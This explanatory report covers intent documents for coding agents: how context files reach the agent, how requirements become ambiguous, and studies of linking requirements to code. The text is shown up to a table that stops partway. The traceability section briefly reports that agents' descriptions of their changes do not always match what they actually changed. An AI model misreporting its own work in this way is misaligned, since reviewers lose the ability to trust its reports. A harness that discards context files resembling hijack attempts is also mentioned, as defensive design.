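# Written Statements of Intent as a Standard for Checking Autonomous Software Agents

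## What statements of intent are and how software agents use them

An intent document states what people want from a software system and from the automated agents that work on it. The document is versioned, which means it is stored with the code in a system such as Git that keeps every past state of a file and records who changed it. A requirement is a single statement in the document that the software or the agent must satisfy.

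Engineers have held for about five decades that a specification should come before the code, as Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues recount in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026). They have known for just as long that specifications take a lot of work to write, go out of date, and are hard to connect to the code that satisfies them. Programs built on language models can now produce software from plain English, and they can also draft the specification in minutes. This makes writing specifications less of a burden, but it doesn't obviously help with the other two problems. Meanwhile, a team that delegates its programming and reads only part of the resulting code needs something to check that code against, and the statement of intent is the natural candidate.

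### What a coding agent does in a session

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, the harness, which lets the model act on a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt again. This continues, sometimes through hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user asking Anthropic's agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors,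 searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

The model keeps nothing between those requests, so Codex resends the conversation so far each time. The model's only memory within a session is this growing prompt, which has a maximum size called the context window. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary (compaction), and Anthropic warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. By default, a new session starts with none of the earlier conversation, though users can reopen an old session and Claude Code saves some notes for itself between sessions.

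The agent can still read the code, but code doesn't always show which alternatives were rejected. In an example from *Context Anchoring* (Garg, 2026), Garg was building a notification service and decided to use an existing library, BullMQ, directly for retrying failed messages, rejecting a wrapper around it as needless indirection. The finished code shows BullMQ in use but not the rejected wrapper, so an agent in a colleague's session may well propose the wrapper again. Garg's remedy was a file of under fifty lines listing decisions, reasons and rejected alternatives. It brought a new session up to date in thirty seconds, with no need to reconstruct forty-five minutes of conversation. This is one engineer's account of one feature, but whatever the timings, an agent does not have a decision that is missing from the code, the prompt and the files it opens.

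### How a context file reaches the agent

A context file is an intent document that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. The two common names are CLAUDE.md, for Claude Code, and AGENTS.md, an open format that many agents share. Both are ordinary text files with headings and bullet points. The AGENTS.md website describes the format as "a README for agents" with no required fields.

Agents load these files in different ways. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex starts at the top folder of the project and works down to the folder where the user launched it, taking at most one file from each. It joins the files in that order and stops adding them once they reach a size limit, 32 KiB by default. The joined text enters the prompt before the user's first request, in a message with the role "user". Bolin ranks that role third of four in priority, after system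 and developer and before assistant.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the working folder and every folder above it as a user message after the system prompt. It loads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders when it first opens something there. By default, it reads AGENTS.md only where it finds no CLAUDE.md.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found further variants. Mistral Vibe adds a nested context file only once the agent reads a file beneath it. Hermes takes the first match from a fixed list of file names and drops the whole file if a scan finds text resembling an attempt to hijack the agent.

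So two agents in the same repository can work from different instructions. For example, if a team relies on AGENTS.md, a developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md will, by default, stop Claude Code from reading the team's file in their own sessions. An agent that seems to ignore a requirement may never have received it, so it helps to check first which files the agent loaded. Anthropic and OpenAI both document ways to list them.

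Loading a file only adds its text to the model's context. Anthropic calls these files "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. For anything that must hold every time, it recommends a hook, a script that the harness runs at a set point and that can block an action regardless of the model's output. A more specific file also "overrides" a general one only loosely. *Harness Engineering* points out that in Codex, the nearer file takes precedence only in the sense that its text comes later.

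### The main forms of intent document

Context files mix rules about what the agent should do with descriptions of the code, which anyone can check against the code itself. The sample context file for a payments service in Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (SDLC stands for "software development lifecycle") has both. "Money is always BigDecimal, never double" is a rule about number formats, and the line that places business logic in the folder `core/` is a description.

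Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, studied the context files that about a quarter of popular GitHub projects have, splitting them into 341,852 statements and using language models to label each one. In the average project, 52.6% of statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and 17.6% were references such as commands and pointers to other files. The split between rules and descriptions is approximate, since a human reviewer agreed with the models on it only 82–83% of the time. The median project had 818 words of instructions, and 74.0% of directives came without a reason.

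Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 context files and sorted the contents of a sample of 332 by hand into sixteen categories. Most files covered how to run the tests (75.9%), implementation details such as code style (70.8%), architecture (68.1%), the development process (65.1%) and how to build and run the program (63.0%). Fewer covered security (14.8%), performance (14.5%) or the user interface (8.7%). A typical testing entry gives the command for each set of tests and how long it takes, with a warning in capitals not to cancel it. All of this helps an agent get work done, but rather little of it concerns what the finished product should do for the people who use it.

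Zietsman (2026), in *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, reached a similar conclusion from 34 AGENTS.md files. The most common type gives the agent working instructions but no way to judge whether the result is complete or correct. Three language models scored the files, and although their average scores ranged from 2.24 to 3.68 out of 5, the same type was most common with all three. A few of the files contained only a pointer to another file, which in one case did not exist.

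A specification is an intent document that states what a feature or system must do. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes it from a context file, which applies to every session, whereas a specification matters only to tasks that create or change the functionality it covers. Kiro, Amazon's tool for spec-driven development, produces a requirements document, a design document and a task list, in that order, and gives each requirement acceptance criteria in the form "given … when … then …".

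Specifications usually include some detail about how to build the software, although in theory they leave it out. Agarwal and colleagues had a model examine 1,000 specifications from active public repositories and estimated that nearly all contained requirements and 77.6% also contained implementation detail. Most of the toolmakers they interviewed wanted such detail excluded, but users added it where they did not trust the agent to work it out. This detail complicates checking, because a change can behave correctly but use a different library from the one the specification names, and somebody then has to decide whether that is a failure.

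Anthropic's playbook adds a document before the specification. A person discusses an idea with the model, which writes it up as `intent.md`; the originator corrects the file and a product owner approves it. From this the agent derives `spec.md`, which the product owner reviews, and then `plan.md`, which an engineer accepts before the agent writes any code. In the worked example, an insurer's customers phone to ask about the status of their claims. Its `intent.md` sets out the problem, the proposed outcome (claim status on the customer website), who is affected, an open question about outside loss adjusters, and two constraints: no new personal data in the web session, and existing authentication only. The first step in the sample `plan.md` applies the second constraint by placing the new function behind the existing login. Its "Proof" section lists a test of the four claim states and a screenshot,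 but nothing about personal data. This is only an illustration, but a real project could lose a requirement in the same way even if a person approved every document.

The remaining form is the project-wide principle. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a proposal by Marri for a versioned, machine-readable "constitution" of security constraints that govern all later code generation. The constraints come from regulation and a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Anthropic's playbook describes a more modest version, the skill, which is a folder of instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for it. The sample skill requires, among other things, that every operation that changes data leave an audit record. An agent can finish a feature specification but never a principle like this one, because any later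 change might break it.

### Böckeler's three levels

Teams differ in how long they keep a specification and how much authority they give it over the code. Böckeler tried three tools in September 2025 and distinguished three levels.

At the first level, spec-first, someone writes the specification before the code and the agent uses it for the task at hand, so the document has to be correct only for that task. At the second, spec-anchored, the team keeps the document and edits it as the feature changes. To keep it correct, they have to check whether each code change requires a change to the document too. At the third, spec-as-source, people edit only the specification, never the code. The specification then also has to be complete, because the generator fills in whatever is left open and may do so differently next time.

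Engineers already work at the third level when they generate the skeletons of web servers from formal interface descriptions. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) gives this example, but considers the approach practical only where people have good reason to trust the generator. It also notes that the more authority a specification has over the code, the more discipline it takes to keep the two aligned.

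Every approach that Böckeler found was at least spec-first, but many were vague about how the specification should be maintained. It is hard to tell from repositories whether teams maintain theirs. Agarwal and colleagues found that 81.5% of specification files had a single recorded commit, meaning that nobody had revised them since adding them. Much of this is by design rather than neglect. OpenSpec, one of the two tools that dominate their sample, writes a new file for each change and archives it when the change is complete, and in repositories that use it, archived files outnumber maintained ones by about three to one. In interviews, most toolmakers said they kept living specifications, while users were divided between maintaining specifications, accumulating change records and throwing them away. An agent that opens an old change record may mistake it for a current requirement.

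### Three questions, and the terms for answering them

An online shop's intent document might contain the requirement "Abandoned carts are deleted after 30 days." An agent assigned to write the nightly clean-up follows the document if its code deletes those carts at 30 days.

In December a developer raises the limit in the code to 60 days so that holiday shoppers can find their carts again, but doesn't update the document. The next agent to follow the document faithfully will change the limit back to 30. Or the legal department decides that the shop must keep any cart involved in a payment dispute for a year, and nobody updates the code or the document. The tests still pass and the document still matches the code, but both are wrong about disputed carts.

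Checking an agent against a written statement of intent involves three questions: whether the agent follows the document, whether the document matches the code, and whether the document still expresses what people want. Answering one does not settle the others, partly because each needs different evidence. The first needs a record of what the agent received and what it did. The second needs a comparison of the document with the code, which a machine can partly carry out. The third requires asking people, which no comparison of files can replace. Practitioners seem to concentrate on delivery; those whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed described checking code against the specification mainly when they completed a change, and seldom afterwards.

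The shop means the cart requirement as a rule, so a 60-day limit in the code would be a bug. But the wording could also be read as a description, in which case the code may be fine and the document needs correcting.

A trace link is a recorded connection between a requirement and the code that implements it or the test that checks it, such as a comment in the clean-up job that includes the requirement's number. If nobody has recorded the links, a tool can search for them, and precision and recall measure how well it does. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the tool reports. If sixteen places in the code relate to abandoned carts, and the tool reports ten places, eight of them correct, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

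A check on an agent's change can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes work that breaks a requirement, as when a check approves a clean-up job that waits 60 days instead of the required 30. A false rejection fails work that meets the requirement, as when a check fails a correct 30-day job because the function has an unexpected name. A team can eliminate either error if it fully accepts the other. For example, a check that fails every change never lets a bad one through, but it also rejects every correct one. The two errors also have different consequences, since a false acceptance lets faulty work reach customers, while a false rejection sends the agent back to repair code that was already right.

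## Writing a statement that can be checked

Counting false acceptances and false rejections only makes sense if people agree on what the requirement means. Two careful developers could build different clean-up jobs from a seemingly clear requirement like "Abandoned carts are deleted after 30 days", and each could argue that their job satisfies it.

### How requirements become ambiguous

Requirements engineers studied this problem long before coding agents existed. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) catalogues the ways software requirements and legal contracts become ambiguous.

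Sometimes a single word or phrase makes a statement ambiguous. One of their examples prescribes a small display format "for up to 12 aircraft" and a large one otherwise, so with exactly twelve aircraft a developer can defend either format. A word can also cover two things that the software will later have to tell apart. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, describe an order system whose status "cancelled" covers both orders the customer cancelled and orders the system closed because payment never arrived. If the company later wants to separate the two, its old records may not show which is which.

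In other sentences, the words are clear but can be grouped in more than one way. One rule in the handbook raises an alert for aircraft that are non-friendly and have an unknown mission or could soon enter restricted airspace. A friendly aircraft that could soon enter that airspace triggers the alert if "non-friendly" applies only to aircraft with an unknown mission, but not if it applies to both conditions.

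Writers also leave out facts and cases. Another example in the handbook tells engineers to shut off some pumps if the water level in a tank stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The writer didn't mention that the tank has waves. With waves, "the water level" could mean the average over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the other readings, so large, fast waves could make the water dangerously high without triggering the shut-off. Berry and colleagues admit that they saw no ambiguity in the sentence either.

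Unconscious disambiguation happens when a reader assumes that the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. Asking readers whether a statement is clear is therefore a poor test, because people who interpret it differently will all say yes. The requirements researcher Davis suggested asking ten people what a sentence means. Berry and colleagues point out that an eleventh person might still find another reading, so they settle for a document that enough of the people who matter understand well enough.

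Two requirements can each be clear and still conflict. The shop's 30-day deletion and the legal department's one-year hold conflict only when a cart is involved in a payment dispute, and nobody will notice this by reading either requirement alone.

A missing reason makes all of these faults harder to repair, because a reader would use the reason to settle cases the writer didn't foresee. A stray copy of a deleted cart in a backup hardly matters if the shop deletes carts to save storage, but it matters a lot if the shop deletes them to protect customers' privacy. Most directives in the context files that Zarzycki studied came without a reason.

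According to *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026), developers used to fill gaps in a task description by remembering earlier discussions or asking a colleague. An agent can ask the person prompting it, but often someone else has the answer. The agent then guesses or ignores the missing part, and its result still looks complete.

### The cart requirement, rewritten

The shop's requirement doesn't specify when an "abandoned" cart's 30 days begin. A developer could count from the day the customer created the cart, last changed it or last visited the shop. A customer who looks at the same cart every week without changing it would keep it forever if the count starts at the last visit, but lose it under the other two readings. "Deleted" could mean hidden from the customer, removed from the live database, or removed from every backup and report as well. The 30 days could be calendar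 days in the shop's time zone or periods of 24 hours. Worse, the requirement sets no deadline, so a job that deletes carts after 60 days would literally satisfy it, because day 60 also comes after day 30.

Zhang and Xia, in *Alignment*, a checklist for use before coding starts, recommend settling what the key terms mean, what the exceptions and limits are, what is out of scope and what exactly counts as accepted. Only the shop can supply the answers, but with some plausible ones the requirement might become:

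> The shop deletes abandoned carts because it does not want to keep customers' shopping data for longer than customers are likely to need it. An abandoned cart contains at least one item and has not become an order. Its age is the time since the customer last added an item, removed an item or changed a quantity. Viewing the cart does not reset its age. The clean-up job starts at 02:00 UTC every night and permanently deletes from the live database every abandoned cart that is at least 720 hours (30 days) old when the job starts, and no younger cart. However, if a cart is linked to a payment dispute, the job does not delete it until 365 days after the dispute opened. This statement does not cover backups, which the shop overwrites every 35 days, or sales reports, which contain no customer details.

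Two readers can now check the same cases and reach the same verdict. On 31 March the job must delete a cart that the customer last changed at 02:00 UTC on 1 March, and it must leave a cart changed one minute later until the following night. The 60-day job fails the check, and so does a job that counts from the customer's last visit. Another reader may still ask how to count a cart's age when a guest logs in and the shop merges two carts.

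The new version is many times longer than the old one, which is typical. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, used the handbook's rules to rewrite five ambiguous requirements from a real project. This took about half a day, without checking the new wording with the customer. The average length rose from 25 to 46 words. Reviewers then found four of the five unambiguous. The fifth still contained a vague word, and removing it would have meant prescribing a specific solution, which the customer had not asked for.

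Clear wording is also not always sufficient, since some instructions concern how the agent works and leave no trace in the finished code.

### What ambiguity does to checking

If two readers disagree about a requirement, one will count as a false acceptance what the other counts as correct, and the check's error rates lose their meaning. The size of this problem is easiest to see in behaviour specifications, a different kind of intent document in which AI companies set out how their models should respond to users.

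Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write more than 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wants a punchy paragraph for a board meeting, promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Doing the task as asked conflicts with giving sound business advice. The researchers sent the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

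Models from different companies are trained differently, so much of that spread may have nothing to do with any one document. The more relevant test used only OpenAI's specification and five of OpenAI's models. Three model judges (language models that decide whether work satisfies a requirement) each received the complete specification, a request and a response, and labelled the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, but two judges flagging responses at random at the rates of o3 and Gemini would agree about 54% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42.

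Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the text rather than to oversights. For example, one user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two established theories conflicted with the principle of factual accuracy. The specification didn't settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

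The specification also contained hidden conflicts. It told models to assume good intentions and to stay within safety limits, but for some requests with a possible research use, answering broke one principle and refusing broke the other. By majority vote of the judges, all five OpenAI models failed on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. A company can therefore find passages that need rewriting by looking for requests on which its models disagree.

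These requests were deliberately hard and the judges date from 2025, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary software requirements. Better judges would presumably make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't work out a meaning that the text doesn't contain.

De Bruijn and Dekkers studied a failed software project whose contractor blamed ambiguous requirements. Three experienced professionals separately wrote down how they understood each of 102 requirements, then met to compare. They had read 66 of the 102 in more than one way. But when the researchers traced 40 of the serious faults that testers had reported, only one came from an ambiguous requirement, which was that batch jobs finish "within a reasonable time frame". The resulting performance work took about 550 hours. At least 14 of the 40 faults concerned behaviour for which the researchers could find no requirement.

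The contractor had known from the start that the document was unclear, and had held workshops with the customer to clarify it. De Bruijn and Dekkers, who studied only this one project, speculate that ambiguity does more harm in a document that looks good, because developers are less inclined to question it. That possibility is worrying for teams whose specifications come from a language model, which can produce a polished document even when no one has settled the details.

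The wording of a requirement also affects how well automatic methods find the code that implements it. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, studied 189 descriptions of what users do with a tourism system and a healthcare system. The correct links between these descriptions and the code were already known. They labelled the descriptions for 28 possible defects, ran five automatic methods of finding links, and estimated how each defect changed the methods' precision and recall. Twelve defects varied too little in the data to analyse. Of the other sixteen, thirteen had at least a weak effect on at least one of four performance measures.

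That count is less impressive than it looks because Hey and Frattini called an effect weak if zero lay outside the range that had a 50% probability of containing the true value. A defect with no effect would pass that test about half the time on any one measure. The evidence is firmer that long steps, negatives and words such as "it" that refer back to earlier text all lowered precision, and that performance was worse on every measure when the description of one function was scattered over several places. Hey and Frattini inferred the scattering from the known links, so their measure of it is approximate. Implementation detail, which textbooks treat as a defect, seemed to help slightly, possibly because the requirement then shares more words with the code.

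The rewritten cart requirement has several negatives and several uses of "it", so a text that people can check reliably may be harder for a tool to link. The study covered only two systems, which is too few to justify rewording requirements to suit the tool.

### Agreeing on the intent before the agent starts

Tacheny and colleagues propose a procedure for closing the gaps before an agent builds anything. A Project Master owns the project and appoints a Change Master for each change. The Change Master assembles a small team of Leads, who each represent one discipline, such as business, architecture or quality. There are seven steps:

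1. Describe: the Project Master writes down the intent as they first understand it, including why the change matters and what is out of scope.
2. Analyse: some of the Leads examine the change from their own discipline. An architect identifies what it will touch, for instance, and a quality Lead looks for what will be hard to verify.
3. Review: other Leads, who took no part in the analysis, each write down risks, open questions and a verdict of approved or rejected. The Change Master looks for gaps in the text as a whole.
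4. Align: everyone meets to settle the gaps. The Change Master records the decisions and gives the final go or no-go. A Lead's rejection opens a discussion but is not a veto.
5. Build: the text and the team are now frozen. Only the Change Master operates the agent, which has to ask about any decision left open instead of guessing.
6. Validate: the team compares the product with the text. Small corrections send the change back to step 5, and a new understanding of what people want sends it back to the first four steps.
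7. Update knowledge: a second agent proposes changes to the project's knowledge base, which records how the product works and the reasons for past decisions. The Change Master reviews and applies them, and the change isn't finished until this is done.

The reviewers write down their readings before they meet. This is to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. Suppose the architect opens the meeting by explaining how the job will delete carts from the live database. A privacy specialist who had assumed that "deleted" included the backups may go along with this without noticing the difference. If both have already written down their readings, the difference is on paper. De Bruijn and Dekkers also had their three professionals write before meeting.

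Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure produces better software. It comes from Ni2, a company of about 50 people where Tacheny works. About ten employees have used the supporting platform since early 2026. When the paper appeared, they had opened 19 changes, some of them unfinished, and most team members described the approach positively. Researchers are preparing a controlled experiment in which some groups of students will follow the procedure and others will work on the same problem however they like. The researchers will compare how long each change takes and how well the result matches what was intended.

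### Requirements that arrive after coding has begun

Most work with coding agents starts with much less preparation. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes programming tasks reconstructed from real sessions, and 87.6% of those tasks drew on at least one message the user sent after the opening request.

In *Requirements After the First Edit* (2026), Jiang, Cheng and colleagues measured how much of their earlier code agents discard after a late requirement. Vaughan (2026) summarises the paper in *The 2× Rework Tax*. They analysed 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, and replayed the recorded edits to see what code existed when each new requirement arrived. In the five edits after a late requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines that they had written earlier, compared with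 29.4 lines after similar edits without one, a ratio of 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). About three-quarters of the discarded lines had survived at least three earlier edits, so most of the discarded code was already settled.

However, the measure overcounts because it can treat moved or reformatted lines as deleted. In a validation sample, only 40% of the method's flags were correct. With stricter matching, the ratio fell to 1.66, and its interval just included 1, the value that indicates no difference.

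In a controlled experiment on 25 tasks, some agents received a constraint at the start and others received it in a second round. In the second round, agents given the constraint late changed 9.3 lines on average, while the others changed 0.1, as expected, since they had already dealt with it. Over both rounds, one of the two models tested changed fewer lines when the constraint came late. Final correctness was 92.9% with the late constraint and 95.0% with the early one. On small tasks, then, stating a requirement late seems to do some harm, but not much.

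Nearly half of the late requirements (48.7%) narrowed what the agent was allowed to do, and 32.1% added something new. Only about a tenth contradicted what the user had said before. The researchers attributed 82.1% to the user's preferences and 16.0% to the user's reaction to a partial result. Vaughan concludes that users could nearly always have stated these requirements at the start, and recommends an instruction in AGENTS.md that makes the agent ask for the desired behaviour, the constraints and the motivation before it edits a file. Asking takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but the data don't establish Vaughan's conclusion, because a transcript can't show whether users already had a preference before they expressed it.

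### How much to settle in advance

The main argument against detailed specifications is that people often don't know what they want until they see it. In *A Blast from the Past*, Tornhill objects to treating implementation as merely carrying out a known scope, because building helps people discover the scope. The interviews in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) fit this view, as teams build a first version of an agent, watch what it does and then revise the requirements. The online shop might learn that 30 days is too short only when customers complain in December, and more careful wording in March would not have revealed it.

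Detail also adds work. Somebody has to write it, everybody has to review it, and each extra statement is one more to revise when plans change. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler tried three tools and found too much reviewing and a false sense of control. The false sense of control may be the more serious problem, because a long and precise document gives readers little reason to look for what it leaves out. The rewritten cart requirement, for example, looks complete but doesn't cover merged carts.

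Defenders of specifications mostly accept that these documents are incomplete. Brooker (2026) describes the specification as what people keep revising, instead of the code. Microsoft's *Spec amendment* calls for someone to propose an amendment to the specification when a discovery during coding would change what users see or what counts as acceptable. The team then has less reason to put too much work into the specification at the start, and it keeps a record of what it learned. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* points out that a thin prompt also creates work, because someone has to repeatedly review the output, clarify the goal and ask for changes.

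This works well for aims that people discover late, but it does less to reduce the work involved, since every amendment also needs an author and a reviewer. It is still unclear how far to refine a statement before giving it to an agent, and Wang and Liu propose gradual refinement only as a hypothesis to test. In the meantime, a reasonable guide is how hard a wrong guess would be to undo. The shop can't recover a customer's cart once the job and the backup schedule have both run, so it should decide what "abandoned" means before the job first runs. It can settle the wording of a reminder email after somebody has seen a draft.

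## Linking each requirement to the code that carries it out

Once the online shop has settled what "abandoned" means, a reviewer checking an agent's change still has to know which code to read. The nightly clean-up job deletes the carts, but it relies on other code to record when a customer last changed a cart and to mark carts that are part of a payment dispute. If that code does either incorrectly, the job will delete the wrong carts, and the fault may be in files that never mention deletion. A complete set of trace links would lead the reviewer to all three places.

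### Why links decay

Research on trace links goes back to Gotel and Finkelstein's 1994 analysis of what they called the requirements traceability problem. They described traceability as the ability to follow a requirement back to the people and reasons behind it and forward to the code and its use. Most of the problems they found were in tracing backward. Tools that search for links mostly trace forward, from requirement to code, so they help check whether the document matches the code but not whether it still expresses what people want.

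Safety standards for cars, medical devices and aircraft require manufacturers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that verifies it. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, argues that these links decay because teams usually keep them in a spreadsheet or requirements tool outside the code. People rename or drop requirements there while developers move and rewrite the code. No program compares the two, so a developer can delete the function that carries out a requirement without getting a warning. Keeping the links current by hand is also expensive. In a survey of 55 practitioners that Schlathölter cites, 80% called cost the main barrier to adopting traceability.

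Coding agents add to the problem because they produce a lot of code, typically without linking it to requirements. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) warns that a team can't safely rebuild the links from agents' descriptions of their changes, since these don't always match what the agents changed.

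### What links are worth to the people who use them

This upkeep makes sense only if people work better with links. Mäder and Egyed tested this in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). They gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing projects, with trace links for only half of the tasks. The participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on programming skill. They solved 461 tasks, according to itemis, a company that sells traceability software. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. In an earlier report by the same two researchers, on 52 people, the figures were 21% and 60%.

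Those are large gains, but a sketch on paper mainly shows whether someone found the right places to change, which is where links ought to help most. It doesn't show whether the finished code would work. Schlathölter goes further and calls outdated links actively harmful. That is plausible, since a wrong link sends a developer to the wrong file, but the experiment can't confirm it because it compared having links with having none. It is also unclear whether agents would gain as much as people do, because an agent can search a repository far faster.

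### Recovering links by retrieval

Recovering unrecorded links is hard because true links are rare. Banerjee and colleagues used three systems with known links: eTour (tourism), iTrust (healthcare) and Dronology (drone control). Hey and Frattini also studied eTour and iTrust. The three systems have 246 requirements in total. Pairing each requirement with every code file in its system gives 46,822 pairs, of which 987, or about one in 47, are true links.

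The usual method has two steps. First, a program converts every requirement and every file into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each requirement, it keeps the twenty files with the closest embeddings. Then a language model classifies each of those files separately as linked to the requirement or not. Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt LiSSA, a leading tool of this kind, using GPT-5 for the second step.

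A file that misses the top twenty never reaches the model. Of the 987 true links, the first step lost 411, and GPT-5 then rejected another 175. In the iTrust system, the first step lost 134 true links and GPT-5 rejected only 15, but in eTour the first step lost 60 and GPT-5 rejected 79. So a longer list of candidates would help, but GPT-5 would still reject some true links.

One eTour use case, a step-by-step description of what a user does, covers a tourist leaving feedback about a site. The system checks that the tourist hasn't already left feedback there, validates the form, stores the vote and comment, and adds the site to the tourist's list of visited sites. Six files have true links to this use case. Retrieval finds two of them, and GPT-5 finds four when it reads the whole repository with a cautious prompt.

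| File | Connection to the feedback use case | Retrieval | One agent reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDBVisitBC | Declares an operation for inserting feedback | Found | Found |
| DBVisitPR | Stores the vote and comment | Found | Found |
| IDBVisitPR | Declares another operation for inserting feedback | Missed | Found |
| CulturalHeritageVisitChecker | Validates the form | Missed | Found |
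| ControlData | Validates visits in 30 of its 281 lines | Missed | Missed |
| SiteTableModel | Never mentions feedback, visits, ratings or comments | Missed | Missed |

Banerjee and colleagues think retrieval probably missed four files because the files' wording differs too much from the use case. That explanation fits SiteTableModel well but IDBVisitPR poorly, since IDBVisitPR closely resembles the two files that retrieval found. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who trusted the two recovered links wouldn't open the file that validates the form, so they wouldn't notice if an agent had broken it.

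The single agent did better on this use case, but four of the eight files it proposed have no true link to it.

### Reading the whole repository

Many language models released since 2025 have context windows large enough to hold a small repository. Banerjee and colleagues used this in a method called Tracer, which gives GPT-5 one requirement and all the code files, then asks which files are linked to that requirement. They tried two prompts. The conservative one asks for the links and the reasoning behind them. The recall-seeking one adds an instruction to maximise recall and "prefer false positives over false negatives".

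With the conservative prompt, reading everything instead of using retrieval raised average recall from 42.3% to 50.4% and barely changed precision, which went from 43.6% to 43.5%. The added instruction had a much bigger effect, raising recall to 80.9% but lowering precision to 17.8%.

How much the wider view helps depends on the code. In iTrust, 216 of the 226 classes (units of code, mostly one per file) have explanatory comments, and the file names are consistent. The use cases are often vague about who does what, but GPT-5 could fill in the missing context from the comments, and recall with the conservative prompt rose from 47.9% to 64.3%. In eTour, whose developers documented it in Italian, some translated comments describe the opposite of what the code does. Banerjee and colleagues argue that such errors mislead a model that reasons about behaviour more than they mislead a method that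 matches words.

In Dronology, recall with the conservative prompt rose only from 24.1% to 25.7%, partly because a few requirements apply to much of the code. One requires every waypoint to have a longitude, a latitude and an altitude, and the benchmark links it to 76 of the system's 184 files. GPT-5 found two of those files with the conservative prompt and 28 with the recall-seeking one. The 76 include a class named DummyLockObject, so some of the misses may depend on how broadly the people who compiled the benchmark interpreted a link. Still, intent documents contain many requirements like this. Anthropic's sample rule that every operation that changes data must leave an audit record would have links throughout a codebase, and a tool that found only two of them would help a reviewer little.

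### Debate between agents

A single agent has no chance to reconsider a file it rejected. Banerjee and colleagues' Debater method gives the requirement and all the code to two instances of GPT-5. One lists the files that should be linked to the requirement, the other lists those that shouldn't, and both give reasons. They then exchange lists, and each argues for moving particular files to its own list. A third instance, acting as judge, reads the arguments from both rounds and produces the final list.

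The second look helped with one use case from iTrust, in which a health worker opens a laboratory procedure and sees, among other things, the names of the patient and the technician. The record of the procedure stores only identification numbers, so the system has to look up the names elsewhere. AuthDAO is one of the files that do this, but its documentation describes it as handling authentication and doesn't mention laboratories. With the conservative prompt, the single agent found one of the six linked files, while debate found three, including AuthDAO, which the single agent had missed. With the recall-seeking prompt, debate found a fourth, but it proposed sixteen files instead of eight.

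Debate doesn't often recover true links that a single agent misses. Banerjee and colleagues went through 55 of iTrust's use cases by hand and found that it did so in 12 of them when the single agent used the same conservative prompt.

They also tried a simpler arrangement, Corrector, in which one agent proposes links, a critic flags doubtful ones and a third agent revises the list. It roughly halved the number of wrong proposals compared with the single agent, but average recall dropped from 80.9% to 66.5%. The critic may only question links that the first agent proposed, so its flags can only lead to files being removed, and some of the removed files were correct.

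### What this means for a reviewer

Banerjee and colleagues emphasise average precision and recall of 43.6% and 42.3% for retrieval, 17.8% and 80.9% for one agent reading everything, and 24.5% and 71.0% for debate. These results differ in prompt as well as method, because retrieval had the conservative prompt and the other two methods had the recall-seeking one. The table separates the two differences. Its last two columns convert precision into the number of proposed links a reviewer has to read for each true one, and recall into the number of true links missing from the list.

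| Method | Prompt | Average precision | Average recall | Links to read per true link | True links missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Conservative | 43.6% | 42.3% | 2.3 | 58 |
| One agent | Conservative | 43.5% | 50.4% | 2.3 | 50 |
| Debate | Conservative | 35.8% | 60.2% | 2.8 | 40 |
| Retrieval | Recall-seeking | 30.2% | 55.1% | 3.3 | 45 |
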